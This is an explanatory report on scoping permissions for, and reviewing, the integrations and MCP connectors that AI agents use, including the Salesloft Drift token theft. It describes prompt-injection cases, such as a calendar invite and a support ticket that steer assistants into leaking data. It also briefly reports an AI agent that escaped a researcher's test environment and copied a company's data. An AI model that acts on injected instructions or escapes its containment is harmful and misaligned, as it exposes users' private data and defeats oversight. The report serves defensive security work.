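# Permission scoping and review of third-party software integrations used by AI agents

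## How an AI agent gets access to other software

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It might answer mail, edit files, query a database or change code. The model only produces text, so the agent needs integrations to act on anything. An integration is software that lets one program read from or act in another on someone's behalf. AI companies offer integrations, usually called connectors, inside products such as Claude and ChatGPT, but other companies write most of them. Every integration is granted some access to the account or system behind it. Permission scoping means deciding how much access to grant. Review means checking an integration and its maker before people rely on it and again afterwards.

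Permission scoping and review both predate AI agents. Companies have linked calendars, customer databases and chat tools for years, and agents get access through the same mechanisms. Suppose a sales manager wants an AI assistant to arrange her meetings. The assistant has to read the messages in which customers propose times, see when she is free, and add events to her calendar. It does not need to send mail, delete anything or open a colleague's mailbox.

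### From the click to the stored token

At one time, a user would have had to give the assistant her password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012), the standard that most services now use instead, lists the problems with this. The outside application had to store the password, typically in readable form. It got overly broad access, and she could not limit the scope or duration of that access. To shut out one application, she had to change the password, which shut out all of them. A break-in at any one of them exposed the password and all the data it protected.

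Under OAuth, the assistant never receives the password. The manager clicks "connect", and the assistant sends her browser to her mail provider's login page with a list of the permissions it requests. She signs in there, with whatever second factor her company requires. The provider shows her a consent screen listing the requested scopes, which are named permissions such as reading mail or editing calendar events. When she accepts, the provider records her consent (the OAuth grant) and sends her browser back with a short-lived code. The connector exchanges this code for an access token and, usually, a refresh token.

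The connector presents an access token as its credential with each request. The token has particular scopes and a limited lifetime, usually about an hour at Google. The refresh token lasts far longer, and the connector uses it only to get a new access token from the provider's authorization server when the old one expires. The new access token can have the same scopes or fewer.

Whoever operates the connector then stores both tokens in a database. The operator may be the AI company, the mail provider, or a third firm the manager has never heard of. When she types "find an hour with the Lisbon office next week", the model calls a mail search tool, the operator's server attaches the access token, and the mail service checks the token and returns the messages. This requires no further action from her, and neither would copying the tokens out of that database, as thieves did in 2025 with tokens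 held by Salesloft's Drift, an established chat product.

The consent screen is therefore her main chance to judge the request, and it gives her little information. The security vendor Reco, in an article contributed to The Hacker News, points out that a scope labelled "Read your mail" covers every message, attachment and shared thread that the user can open. Reco sells monitoring for this problem and may overstate the danger, but anyone can check what a scope covers in the provider's documentation.

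Many AI products add their own settings after the connection is made, such as letting the assistant search mail or requiring it to ask before it creates an event. Privacy International's *Risks in turning AI chatbots into AI agents... and using MCP* distinguishes connecting a service from permitting actions in it. Scopes can narrow a connection, so its claim that connectors take full access to the service whatever the user later permits is too strong as a general rule. The distinction is still useful, because if the manager switches off a "send mail" tool, her assistant stops calling it, but a token that carries the sending scope can still be used to send mail.

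### Why the grant outlasts the password

Multi-factor login protects only the sign-in. The manager passed that check before she clicked "accept", and later requests carry only the token, with nobody present to answer a prompt. This is also true when someone consents by mistake. Reco describes a criminal service, EvilTokens, that sent people to Microsoft's real login page in early 2026. By completing their second factor there, they gave the operators a refresh token for their mail, files, calendar and contacts. By Reco's count, the service compromised more than 340 organizations in five weeks.

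A password change also often leaves the grant in place, but providers differ, so a company should check its own provider's rule. Microsoft treats a connector that runs on a server and keeps its own secret as a "confidential client". That client's refresh token survives when the user's password expires or the user changes it. It also survives an administrator's reset in the Azure portal, but not one made in the Entra or Microsoft 365 admin centers. The token lasts 90 days by default, but each use yields a new one, so a connector in daily use may never reach the limit. According to a reply in the Okta forum thread *Revoke refresh token after password expiration?*, a refresh token from Okta, which sells login systems to companies, similarly stays valid until someone revokes it.

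Google is the exception that matters for the manager. When a user changes their password, Google cancels both access and refresh tokens for outside applications that use mail scopes, according to its *Automatic OAuth 2.0 token revocation upon password change*. Google (2016) announced that this would include applications with several scopes if at least one was for mail. If the manager's company uses Google, changing her password should therefore end her mail-and-calendar grant, but a connector with only calendar access would probably keep working. Google exempts programs built with its Apps Script tool, even if they use mail scopes, and in 2016 it also exempted applications installed through its Marketplace.

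The dependable way to end access is to revoke the credential, which means cancelling it at the service that issued it. Removing the connector from the AI product's menu may not do this.

### API keys and service accounts

An OAuth grant has a named user, a list of scopes and a place to revoke it. Many integrations instead use an API key, a fixed secret that identifies the caller. Someone creates the key on a settings page and pastes it into the integration's configuration, with no consent screen. Some services let the creator restrict a key or set an end date, but many keys never expire and have broad access. Replacing a key requires finding everywhere someone pasted it.

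A service account is used by software rather than a person. OAuth also supports this, through what Hardt calls the client credentials grant. The application proves its own identity and receives a token under a prior arrangement, without a user taking part. At the manager's company, an administrator could set up a service account that reads every mailbox, so that the assistant can schedule for all staff. An administrator could reasonably want this, because collecting several hundred consents is tedious and people leave. But the credential's reach (everything that someone could read, change or delete with it) grows from one mailbox to all of them, and the access does not end when an employee leaves or changes their password.

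### The Model Context Protocol

Until recently, developers had to connect each outside function to each AI application by hand. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, 2026). MCP is an open standard that lets an application discover and call tools offered by other programs, so one integration can serve many assistants. Anthropic later donated it to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The project reported nearly half a billion monthly downloads of its main developer kits when it announced the July 2026 version (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated builds inflate such counts, so the figure is better evidence of spread among developers than of the number of users.

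The program that offers the tools is an MCP server. For the manager, it might offer separate tools to search mail, list events and create events. It can run on a vendor's machines or on her own laptop, and it usually holds the credential for the service behind it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, the part of the July 2026 specification on credentials, forbids a server to accept or pass along tokens issued for anything other than that server. A remote MCP server for mail that follows this rule therefore needs the assistant's token for the MCP server and a separate token of its own for the mailbox. But authorization is optional in MCP, and servers on a user's own machine take their credentials, often API keys, from its local settings.

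The specification also affects how much a connector requests. A server should state which scopes an operation needs. If it does not, the assistant requests every scope the server lists as supported. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* defends this fallback by arguing that a general-purpose assistant doesn't know enough to choose, so the user and the authorization server can decide during consent. This returns the decision to the manager, who sees the line "Read your mail". The same guidance calls publishing every possible scope a mistake, but the server's author decides which scopes to list.

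A tool description is the text that tells the model what a tool does and when to call it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool has a name, a description and a definition of the inputs it expects, and the model uses these and the user's request to select tools. The description therefore works as an instruction to the model, written by the server's author. A tool may also carry annotations, such as a read-only label, but these are hints. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway.

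### Least privilege, confused deputies and prompt injection

Narrow scopes follow the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder proposed in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Under this principle, every program and every user should hold only the privileges that the job requires. They saw its main benefit as limiting the damage from accidents and errors, so it applies even when nobody has bad intentions. The manager's assistant needs only to read mail, see free time and add events. A token that could also delete the manager's mailbox would be an over-scoped credential, even if the connector never used that power.

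Least privilege does not cover every case, because a program can also misuse access that it legitimately needs. Norm Hardy gave this problem its name, the confused deputy, in 1988. His example was a compiler that let users name a file for its debugging output. The compiler had permission of its own to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics, and the billing records were in the same directory. A user named the billing file, and the compiler overwrote it. The user had no right to touch that file. The compiler had the right, and exercised it for someone who did not. (MCP's security guidance mostly uses the term for a narrower fault, in which one server represents many applications to an outside service, and the user's consent to one lets an attacker's application through.)

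Prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, makes the agent a confused deputy. Language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has placed in a web page, an email or a calendar event, as the MCP post on annotations acknowledged in March 2026. Privacy International cites a demonstration close to the manager's case. A malicious calendar invitation, sent by someone with no access to the mailbox, led an assistant to disclose emails through its Google Calendar and Gmail connectors.

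Simon Willison, a software developer, identified three conditions that together make such theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. The manager's assistant probably meets all three, even with the modest permissions she intended. Her mailbox is private, strangers write to it, and a calendar event can carry text to outside guests. Narrow scopes reduce what an attacker could take or destroy, but they do not make it safe for the assistant to handle hostile mail unsupervised.

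### What an agent changes

An ordinary scheduling program follows a sequence its developer wrote, such as looking up free time, offering a slot and adding the event. A reviewer can read the code and list the calls it might make. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan argue in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) that agents undermine this kind of review because nobody can determine beforehand which tools an agent will call, or in what order. They add that this unpredictability makes agents useful, since people want an agent to try another route when one fails. They work for companies with products in this area, though the argument does not rest on their data.

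Unused permissions are riskier with an agent than with an ordinary program. An ordinary program may have permission to delete mail but no code that does so. That permission is mainly a risk if someone steals the token or alters the program. An agent chooses its calls at run time, after reading text written by strangers. If it has a deletion tool, it may decide to use it when a manager asks for help with "all these old invitations".

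Agents also change who connects software. Engineers used to link two systems after studying both. Now, as Errico and colleagues note, an employee can attach several MCP servers to one assistant and let it decide how data moves between them. A harmless mail search tool may become dangerous when the same assistant can also use a tool that posts to the web, so reviewing each tool separately can miss the problem.

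A person can approve each action, and the MCP specification recommends that someone always be able to refuse a tool call. Approval helps with rare and serious actions such as deletion, but seems less useful for the dozens of small reads in an ordinary task. Privacy International expects tired users to tick the box that always allows access, and the MCP post reports that developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and rely on isolating the agent instead.

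### What a review can ask

When the manager's request reaches her company's security team, the team can ask who made the connector, what it can do, and what has changed since someone approved it. Each question needs different evidence. The maker's identity and record help the team judge the maker's honesty and competence, but they do not show which scopes the token carries. To find out what the connector can do, the team has to look at the scopes, the tools, where the operator keeps the credential, and the other tools in the same assistant. Even a trustworthy company may ask for far more access than scheduling requires, and a dishonest maker may copy the mail elsewhere using a connector with modest scopes.

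A team needs a record of what it approved so that it can detect later changes. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) allows a server's list of tools to change over time, and a vendor can rewrite a tool's description without requesting a new permission scope. If the team approved three tools in March and the server offers five in June, nobody has reviewed the other two.

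## What a vendor's reputation and a directory listing establish

The maker's name is usually the first thing a security team learns about a connector. Suppose the sales manager's scheduling assistant comes from a company whose software her firm has used for ten years, and in the same week an engineer asks for a connector from a two-person start-up. If the security team has only one afternoon for reviews, it will probably spend it reviewing the start-up's connector.

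### The case for relying on reputation

A manager has good reasons to review an established vendor less closely than a start-up. An established vendor employs security staff and pays outside auditors. Its contracts usually oblige it to report a breach, and it would lose business if customers stopped trusting it. A start-up may have none of this, and a fraudulent maker has no reputation to protect. Thousands of other customers have already questioned the large vendor, some of them using better reviewers than the manager's company can afford. Repeating the same security questionnaire would probably find nothing, while nobody may have reviewed the start-up. A team that examines every request equally closely also becomes slow, and employees then connect tools without asking.

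The AI companies rely on reputation too. Anthropic advises users to connect only to developers and organizations they trust, whatever label a connector carries. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* allow only developers who already have a relationship with OpenAI to use a separate connector address for each customer.

This argument holds for fraud, because a company with a public record is much less likely to have built a connector to steal mail. It is harder to say how much else can be learned from the record or from a badge beside the name.

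### What Claude's directory checks

When a developer submits a connector to Claude's directory, Anthropic automatically scans it for compliance with its policy and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Some connectors then get a closer review, in which people test each tool, and connectors that pass get a "Verified" checkmark. The "Custom" label marks connectors that users add themselves and that Anthropic has not reviewed.

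An automated assessment selects connectors for the closer review, and the stated criterion is how useful they are to Claude users. That is reasonable for a directory, but a connector with wide access and few users may never be reviewed closely. Once connected, a Community connector's tools can do as much as a Verified connector's. Anthropic states that verification is not a security audit and that developers can change their tools afterwards.

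The published checklist deals mainly with how tools behave. Anthropic requires developers to put read and write functions in separate tools, describe each tool accurately, and leave out hidden instructions or attempts to steer Claude toward other software. The server must call the developer's own service or one it legitimately represents. Connectors that transfer money are not eligible.

These checks matter because Claude can run a read-only tool without asking but always asks before running a destructive one, so a wrong label could remove the manager's chance to refuse. A correct label doesn't guarantee privacy, either. PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI tools and connectors, notes in *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* that a read-only search still sends the query, which may contain private data, to whoever runs the service.

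The checklist does not cover how broad a connector's OAuth scopes are or how its developer stores tokens for the service behind it. Anthropic says it encrypts the credentials Claude uses for remote connectors, restricts staff access to them, and deletes them when the user disconnects. These measures do not protect the separate token that a vendor's server may hold for the mailbox.

Under its directory terms, Anthropic has no obligation to monitor listed software. Developers must cover claims against Anthropic that arise from their products, and they may not suggest that Anthropic endorses them. The directory policy provides for initial and ongoing reviews but sets no schedule, so a customer cannot know when Anthropic last reviewed a listing.

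A listing also reveals little about the vendor's standing, because Anthropic applies the same review process to everyone and offers no faster track. The software company Tallyfy's guide *How to list your MCP server in Claude Connectors Directory* equates acceptance with being "verified by Anthropic". That is wrong under the present labels, though Tallyfy may have written it under earlier rules.

### What OpenAI checks

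OpenAI now calls its apps "plugins". Before publishing a plugin, OpenAI confirms the identity of the person or business behind it. The developer supplies test prompts, expected responses and a demonstration account. OpenAI then "may perform automated scans or manual reviews", so a customer cannot tell how closely anyone examined a particular plugin.

OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* are stricter on permissions than Anthropic's checklist. A plugin must tell users about every permission it requests, and it may request only those it needs to function. However, OpenAI's list of common reasons for rejection includes failed connections, wrong test results, undisclosed personal data and inaccurate tool labels, but not excessive permissions.

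The rule also defines need by all the features the developer offers, rather than the ones a particular user needs. A mail plugin with twenty tools needs permissions for all twenty, even though the manager uses only three. The plugin could comply fully and still have far more access than her job requires.

After a server is published, OpenAI periodically compares its tools with the definitions on file. It holds new and changed definitions until they pass automated checks. But OpenAI keeps no copy of the server program, so a developer can change what a tool does without changing its definition, and the change takes effect before any scan could detect it. Connectors change often enough for this to matter.

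Both directories screen for impostors. OpenAI verifies names and rejects most unofficial connectors to other companies' services, and Anthropic checks that a server belongs with the service it calls. The manager can therefore be fairly confident that a listed connector with her mail provider's name comes from that provider.

### Verification, marketplace review and audit

Vendors also cite approvals from outside the AI companies. Google verifies public applications that request sensitive scopes, such as access to mail, and asks developers to justify the scopes they want. This review addresses what an integration can access more directly than the directory labels do. But Google judges the request for all of the application's users together, based on the features the developer has declared, and cannot know that the manager's company wants only scheduling.

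Salesforce, which sells customer-database software, runs a security review before it lists an outside product on its marketplace. Such a review can find faults in the submitted product, but it gives much less assurance about how the vendor will guard customers' tokens later. Drift was listed there when thieves used its tokens in 2025.

In a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant reports on a company's controls, such as how it gives staff access and responds to incidents. A Type 1 report describes the controls at one date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a past period. The vendor defines which of its systems the report covers, so a connector launched last month may fall outside it. These reports also commonly list controls that customers must operate themselves, such as limiting access. A careful reader can learn a good deal about the vendor from such a report, but it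 does not list the scopes on the manager's token.

### Probability of misuse and reach

A simple formula shows why this gap matters:

expected loss = probability of misuse × reach

A vendor's reputation affects how likely a credential given to its integration is to be misused, but not how much harm someone could do by using that credential for everything it permits. That harm depends on the permissions granted and the data they expose.

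The figures below are invented for illustration, on the assumption that the established vendor is one-tenth as likely as the start-up to be involved in misuse.

| Connector | Chance of misuse in a year | Cost of full misuse | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Established vendor, all mailboxes and the customer database | 0.5% | $4,000,000 | $20,000 |
| Start-up, one calendar | 5% | $20,000 | $1,000 |
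| Established vendor, one mailbox and one calendar | 0.5% | $100,000 | $500 |

The reputable vendor with the wide grant carries twenty times the start-up's expected loss. For trustworthiness alone to bring that loss down to the start-up's $1,000, the vendor's annual chance of misuse would have to fall to 0.025%, or one in 4,000. No audit or track record could support so precise a claim. The company can get the expected loss below $1,000 by narrowing the grant, which is its own decision.

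If both vendors held the same permissions, the start-up would pose ten times the risk, and checking it more closely would be justified. Reputation is a good way to choose between two connectors with equal access, but a poor reason to give one of them more access.

The formula simplifies real cases. Misuse seldom does all the damage the access allows, and the two factors are not independent, since a thief will go to more trouble for a credential that gives more access.

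A vendor's reputation is most useful for judging the risk that the vendor is dishonest, and somewhat useful for judging the risk of careless coding or a break-in at the vendor. It is of very little use for judging the risk of prompt injection. In an example from PromptArmor, hidden instructions in a Zendesk support ticket lead an assistant to copy an internal article from Confluence into its reply to the customer. Both connectors work as intended, so the products' good reputations do not help.

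Popularity can also raise the probability of a break-in. A vendor with thousands of customers stores credentials for all of them, so one successful break-in gives thieves access to many companies. An attacker who would never have targeted the manager's company may take her token along with the rest. Large vendors can also afford better defences, and it is not obvious which effect is larger in a given case, so wide use is weaker reassurance than it sounds.

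### What testing has found

*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on quality. The researchers searched two indexes of internet-facing machines and confirmed 7,973 live remote MCP servers. About 41% offered their tools without any authentication. Most of the unauthenticated servers they sampled appeared to be tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 internal customer records. Another 2,428 servers used OAuth. The researchers tested 119 of these and found 325 flaws, with at least one in every server.

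The 119 servers are not a random sample of the 7,973. The researchers considered only the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic client registration, a feature that lets an AI application register itself with a login service without prior arrangement. They then removed duplicates, servers that needed no login, and servers they could not test, including 316 with strict enterprise access controls. The sample therefore probably excludes some of the better-guarded servers.

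The selection affects the result because the most common flaw was in the feature used to select the servers. On 114 of the 119 servers, an anonymous caller could register any return address. If a user then approved a misleading login request, the server would send the login code to that address, and whoever controlled the address could take over the session.

The flaws also differ in severity. On 72 servers, the consent page did not show where the login result would go. This makes users easier to deceive, but exploiting it still requires deceiving one. The researchers confirmed the flaws by hand and stopped before accessing real users' data. Nine of the flaws received entries in the public CVE catalogue of vulnerabilities. The study is good evidence that developers often build this part of MCP badly, but it does not show that every remote MCP server has a flaw.

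Zhou and colleagues anonymized the servers in their case studies and did not compare results by the operator's size or reputation, so their study cannot show whether well-known vendors do better.

*When MCP Meets OAuth*, by Obsidian Security, which sells security for cloud software, reports account-takeover flaws in MCP servers run by several well-known organizations, including the payments company Square. If a Square user who had already authorized the MCP server clicked one malicious link, an attacker could take over the connection. The attacker could then use all the permissions the user had granted, and could read transaction history and bank account details. Obsidian chose which cases to describe, so they don't show how common such flaws are among established vendors.

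Obsidian tested 660 login services and found that only 27 supported dynamic client registration. By its account, many vendors therefore built a second login layer into the MCP server, in front of their existing one. A vendor's reputation may come from years of work on the existing system, but the manager's assistant connects through the new layer.

The same cases also show that established vendors can fix reported flaws quickly. Obsidian reported the flaws in July and August 2025, and the vendors had fixed them by late September. A two-person start-up might not have had anyone to receive the report. However, Square's fix was incomplete at first, covering only newly registered applications and leaving earlier ones exposed.

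### A flaw in the official MCP library

Code from the MCP project itself, which many developers build on, has also had flaws. The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026) describes one in the project's Python library. An MCP server specifies which login service an application built with the library should use. Affected versions did not always verify this, so a malicious server could make the application send its login credentials to an attacker. Cycode, the security firm that reported the flaw, used such credentials in a test to obtain a valid token with every permission the application had.

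The maintainers fixed the library in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0. Two of the login methods, which run without a person present, stay vulnerable after the upgrade until the developer also names the expected login service in the settings, so a vendor could truthfully report that it had installed the new version and still be exposed.

The flaw affects applications that connect to MCP servers, not servers built with the library. A company could inherit it by choosing the official code, which is normally the prudent choice. The flaw also partly supports relying on reputation, because the only protection for older versions is to avoid untrusted servers.

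GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Mcp package* lists other flaws in the library from 2026. GitLab's *CVE-2026-52869* (2026) describes one that let anyone who learned or guessed a session's identifier send messages in that session. These flaws are weak evidence that the library is worse than others, because researchers examine official code more closely than obscure code.

Sometimes the maker denies that a flaw exists. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that OX Security claimed it could run commands on six official services of real companies because of the design of Anthropic's original MCP code. Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected and required the user's permission, and that developers were responsible for securing such code. Whoever is right, a customer cannot assume that the best-known company in the supply chain will take responsibility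 for fixing a problem.

### Connectors that call a second AI service

A trustworthy vendor may also pass data to companies the customer has never reviewed. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* reports that 189 of the 487 connectors then in Claude's directory appear to call a second AI service, including those from Box, Zoom, Adobe and Glean. When a user asks Zoom's connector to search past meetings, the query may go to any of twelve outside companies that process data for Zoom's AI features.

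PromptArmor has a commercial interest in the finding, and its article does not explain how it judged each tool. It flagged 386 of 7,517 individual tools, or about one in twenty, so many of the 189 connectors would remain useful with those tools switched off.

Whether an extra AI service is a security problem depends on what the customer's contract with the vendor permits, where the service processes the data, and how long it keeps the data. But a company that approved Box as a file store some years ago may never have considered whether to allow a tool that has an AI model read those files. That is a separate decision, even if Box is as honest and competent as it was then.

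### What reputation can fairly shorten

For an established vendor, the team can spend less time checking who the company is, whether it is likely to survive, and whether it has people to handle a breach. A recent SOC 2 report can replace much of a security questionnaire if it covers the connector. An existing contract can save legal work if its terms extend to the new data flow. For a start-up, the team has to establish all of this from scratch, and it may reasonably refuse broad access if it can't.

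The team should read a connector's scopes and tools just as thoroughly when the vendor is well known, since this takes little time compared with investigating a company. The team also needs to know which other companies receive the data. If a well-known vendor's connector can delete a manager's mail or open her colleagues' mailboxes, a free afternoon is better spent narrowing that connector's permissions than investigating a start-up that can see one calendar.

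## Salesloft Drift, 2025: tokens stolen from an established vendor

Drift is a chat agent for company websites. Salesloft, a sales-software company, bought it in 2024. A security team could reasonably have approved Drift after a short review, and its customers included several security companies, which were better placed than most to judge a vendor. In August 2025, attackers used tokens stolen from Drift to copy data from hundreds of its customers.

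### What Drift did and what it could read

Businesses put Drift's chat window on their websites to let visitors ask questions or reach a salesperson. The Record's *Salesloft hacker broke into GitHub* explains that these businesses typically connected Drift to other systems, including Salesforce, to keep track of their dealings with each person. Drift also offered an integration called Drift Email, which connected to company mailboxes.

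Once a customer connected Salesforce, Drift held OAuth tokens for the customer's Salesforce data. The attackers' queries give a fair idea of how much data those tokens could be used to read. The attackers retrieved accounts, sales opportunities, lists of the customer's own staff, and support cases, according to Google's threat intelligence report on the theft, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025). A sales chat agent has an obvious use for some of this data, but it is less clear why it would need to read thousands of old support cases.

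### From a GitHub account to customers' tokens

Salesloft hired Mandiant, Google's incident-response firm, and published Mandiant's findings in stages on what is now Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*. Between March and June 2025, the attackers had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores source code. They downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated workflows. They then got into Drift's systems on Amazon Web Services, a cloud-hosting service, and took the OAuth tokens for customers' integrations.

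According to Mandiant's final summary, the intrusion lasted from 22 March to 5 September, and the attackers searched for secrets using GitHub personal access tokens, which let a program act as a particular GitHub user. They also copied secrets from environment variables, where programs commonly keep passwords and keys. The attackers may have used these secrets to move from GitHub to AWS, though the summary does not explain how they made that move.

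Accounts differ on how the breach began. Wiz (2025), a cloud-security company, lists an exposed secret and a password attack but gives no supporting detail. CyberScoop noted in September 2025 that Salesloft had not explained how anyone got into its GitHub account, and the final summary does not explain it either. Mandiant's account deserves more weight because Mandiant examined the affected systems, but it does not include the method of entry.

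### The thefts and the response

The attackers began exporting data from Salesforce by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. They copied large volumes of data from many companies, then searched it for AWS keys, passwords, and tokens for Snowflake, a data-storage service. Larsen and colleagues judge that the attackers mainly wanted to collect such credentials. The attackers deleted their query jobs afterwards, but Salesforce's logs survived.

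On 9 August, the attackers also used Drift Email tokens to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. At each company, they could open only the mailboxes connected to Drift.

On 20 August, twelve days after the first known exports, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its marketplace. Salesloft told customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce that the incident did not affect them, but this turned out to be wrong. On 28 August, Google disclosed the mailbox thefts and advised every Drift customer to treat any token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. Salesforce disabled all its integrations with Salesloft products the same day, as Salesforce Ben's *Salesforce Disables All Integrations With Salesloft* reported. Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September and brought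 it back on 16 September.

The kind of credential affected how quickly access ended. Salesloft invalidated the OAuth tokens centrally by changing the keys that identified Drift to other services, but customers who had connected Drift with API keys had to revoke each key themselves at the service that had issued it.

### Why one breach reached so many companies

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) reports that more than 700 organizations were affected. *UNC6395 targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth token theft campaign* (Paganini, 2025) reports that Salesforce had first described them as a small number of customers. Both descriptions may be accurate, because Salesforce has a great many customers.

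Drift stored working tokens for all its customers, so the attackers needed to break in only once. They could then run much the same queries against one customer after another, and each request carried a valid token. Salesforce's core platform had no flaw for customers to patch. A customer's own security measures made little difference unless they restricted how the token could be used.

### Passwords in support cases

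People often paste secrets into support cases without meaning to share them widely. When software fails to connect, a customer may send the support team a log or settings file that may contain a working key. The case stays in the database long after the problem is solved.

Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, had customer support cases stolen from Salesforce. It does not ask customers for credentials, but its staff searched the stolen cases and found 104 Cloudflare API tokens (Cloudflare, 2025). It replaced them all and found no suspicious activity involving them.

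Read access to support cases can therefore turn into much wider access. Read-only permission limits what an integration can do to cases in Salesforce, but an AWS key pasted into a case has whatever permissions its owner gave it, possibly including deletion. The owner may be a customer of the company that installed Drift and may never have heard of it. An estimate of a token's reach should include any credentials in the data it can read.

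There is some evidence that the attackers tried keys they had found. On 9 August, three days before they entered Cloudflare's Salesforce system, they tested a token that appeared to belong to a Cloudflare customer. The token was invalid. Cloudflare could not establish where it came from, but said it may have come from another Drift customer.

### What three customers lost

Cloudflare published an unusually detailed timeline. The attackers logged in on the evening of 12 August and listed the types of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce system. Over the next few days, they counted accounts, contacts and users, studied how the support team handled cases, and checked Salesforce's request limits. On 17 August, they exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes. Salesforce and Salesloft notified Cloudflare on 23 August, six days after the export.

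Cloudflare says the exposure was limited to the cases' subject lines, correspondence and contact details, and did not include attachments. That is what the attackers took, but the token evidently allowed access to more, since they also counted accounts and queried the list of users. They seem to have chosen not to take at least some of the rest.

The search software company Elastic found that its Salesforce system was unaffected and that Drift Email had exposed one mailbox. Although one mailbox can hold a good deal of sensitive material, this loss was much easier to assess than the one at Cloudflare, where staff had to build scanning tools to find out which customers had shared secrets.

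Okta used Drift but lost nothing. The attackers tried to use a stolen token to access Okta's Salesforce system. According to Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025), the attempts failed because they came from an internet address that Okta had not authorized.

All three accounts come from the companies themselves, and each had reasons to present the incident favourably. Okta also sells some of the protections it recommends, but its account is specific and matches Salesloft's statement that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of addresses.

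### What would have prevented the losses

A narrower grant would probably have prevented most of the harm at Cloudflare. The company used Drift to let website visitors contact it, which required Drift only to record enquiries and perhaps look up a visitor's account. If Drift's token had not been able to read support cases, the attackers could not have used it to obtain the correspondence or the 104 API tokens. In Salesforce, an integration's access depends largely on the user account it runs under, so an administrator can give it a separate account that cannot read cases. Cloudflare now recommends least privilege for all such applications and advises against giving vendors administrator accounts. A narrower grant would have helped less at a company that used Drift to answer support questions, because Drift would have needed access to some cases.

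The evidence is strongest for network restrictions, which make a service accept a credential only from listed internet addresses. Okta faced the same attackers with the same kind of stolen token, but it had set this restriction and escaped harm. Salesforce supports such restrictions, and Okta notes that Drift had published its address ranges before the attack, so other customers could have done the same. In late 2025, attackers stole tokens from Gainsight, another Salesforce integration, and Okta, also a Gainsight customer, again escaped harm.

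Many online services do not offer this protection, according to Okta. It probably would not have stopped the attackers if they had sent their queries from Drift's own AWS systems, which they had been inside, using Drift's normal addresses. Salesloft would have been more likely to notice them, however. Okta also recommends binding each token to a cryptographic key held by the application that requested it. This stops a thief who has only the token, but someone who controls the vendor's server may be able to use the key as well.

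A shorter token lifetime would have helped much less. The main export at Cloudflare took just over three minutes, well within the hour an access token usually lasts, and a refresh token would have given the attackers more time. After the incident, Cloudflare began replacing its integration secrets every week. About four and a half days passed between the attackers' first login and the end of the export, so a weekly replacement would have had roughly a 65% chance of falling in that period. But attackers who expected the replacement could have exported the cases on the first evening. They might also have copied the new secret while they were still inside Drift.

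A stricter vendor review might have found some of the weaknesses. Clari/Salesloft says the repairs after the breach included replacing secrets found in code, ending the use of personal access tokens, improving logging and reducing staff privileges. A reviewer with access to Drift's code and cloud settings in early 2025 could have asked for all of these changes. Most customers don't have that access and rely on questionnaires, audit reports and marketplace review, which mainly covers the submitted product.

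After the 2024 break-ins at Snowflake customers, Salesloft and Drift assured their own customers that multi-factor login made a compromise of their Snowflake accounts very unlikely. That may well have been correct, but it could still mislead a reviewer because it did not cover the personal access tokens for GitHub, which work without a second factor. Hundreds of customers had accepted Drift, and one more questionnaire seems unlikely to have changed the outcome. A review of what Drift's token could read would have been more useful, because the customer could have acted on the findings without Salesloft's help.

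Companies could also have reduced the harm by removing secrets from support cases. After the theft, Cloudflare wrote software to find its tokens in the cases. A support team can run such a scan on each message as it arrives, delete any secrets and ask the customer to replace them. This would have denied the attackers the secrets they were mainly looking for, though it would not have protected the rest of the correspondence.

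### The supplier breaches of autumn 2026

The breach at Trigger.dev, which runs background tasks for other companies' software, resembled Drift's in that one supplier held secrets for many customers. Allam (2026), in *Security Disclosure*, reported on 1 November that an attacker had read the environment variables of some customer organizations. The notice does not give the number of organizations or say whether anyone used the secrets.

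WorkOS, which sells login software to developers, had an internal sales tool that was open to the internet and accepted a predictable credential meant for testing. WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) attributes a breach through this tool to an AI agent that had escaped from a security researcher's test environment. The agent copied contact details and summaries of sales and support conversations. This data resembles what was stolen through Drift, but the agent did not need tokens stolen from a supplier to get it.

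Wiz counted at least 14 AI developer platforms, including Trigger.dev, that reported incidents in October and early November, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). It found no common flaw and too little evidence to blame one group for all of them. The largest theft with published figures was at Railway, which hosts applications. iTnews' *App hoster Railway attackers ran up US$740,000 on stolen AI keys* reports that the attacker decrypted the environment variables of up to 100,000 customer workspaces and took tokens for the linked accounts of 1,852 users. Thieves now also use stolen keys quickly. Wiz traced two keys taken from one platform and found that someone had tested both within 30 minutes.

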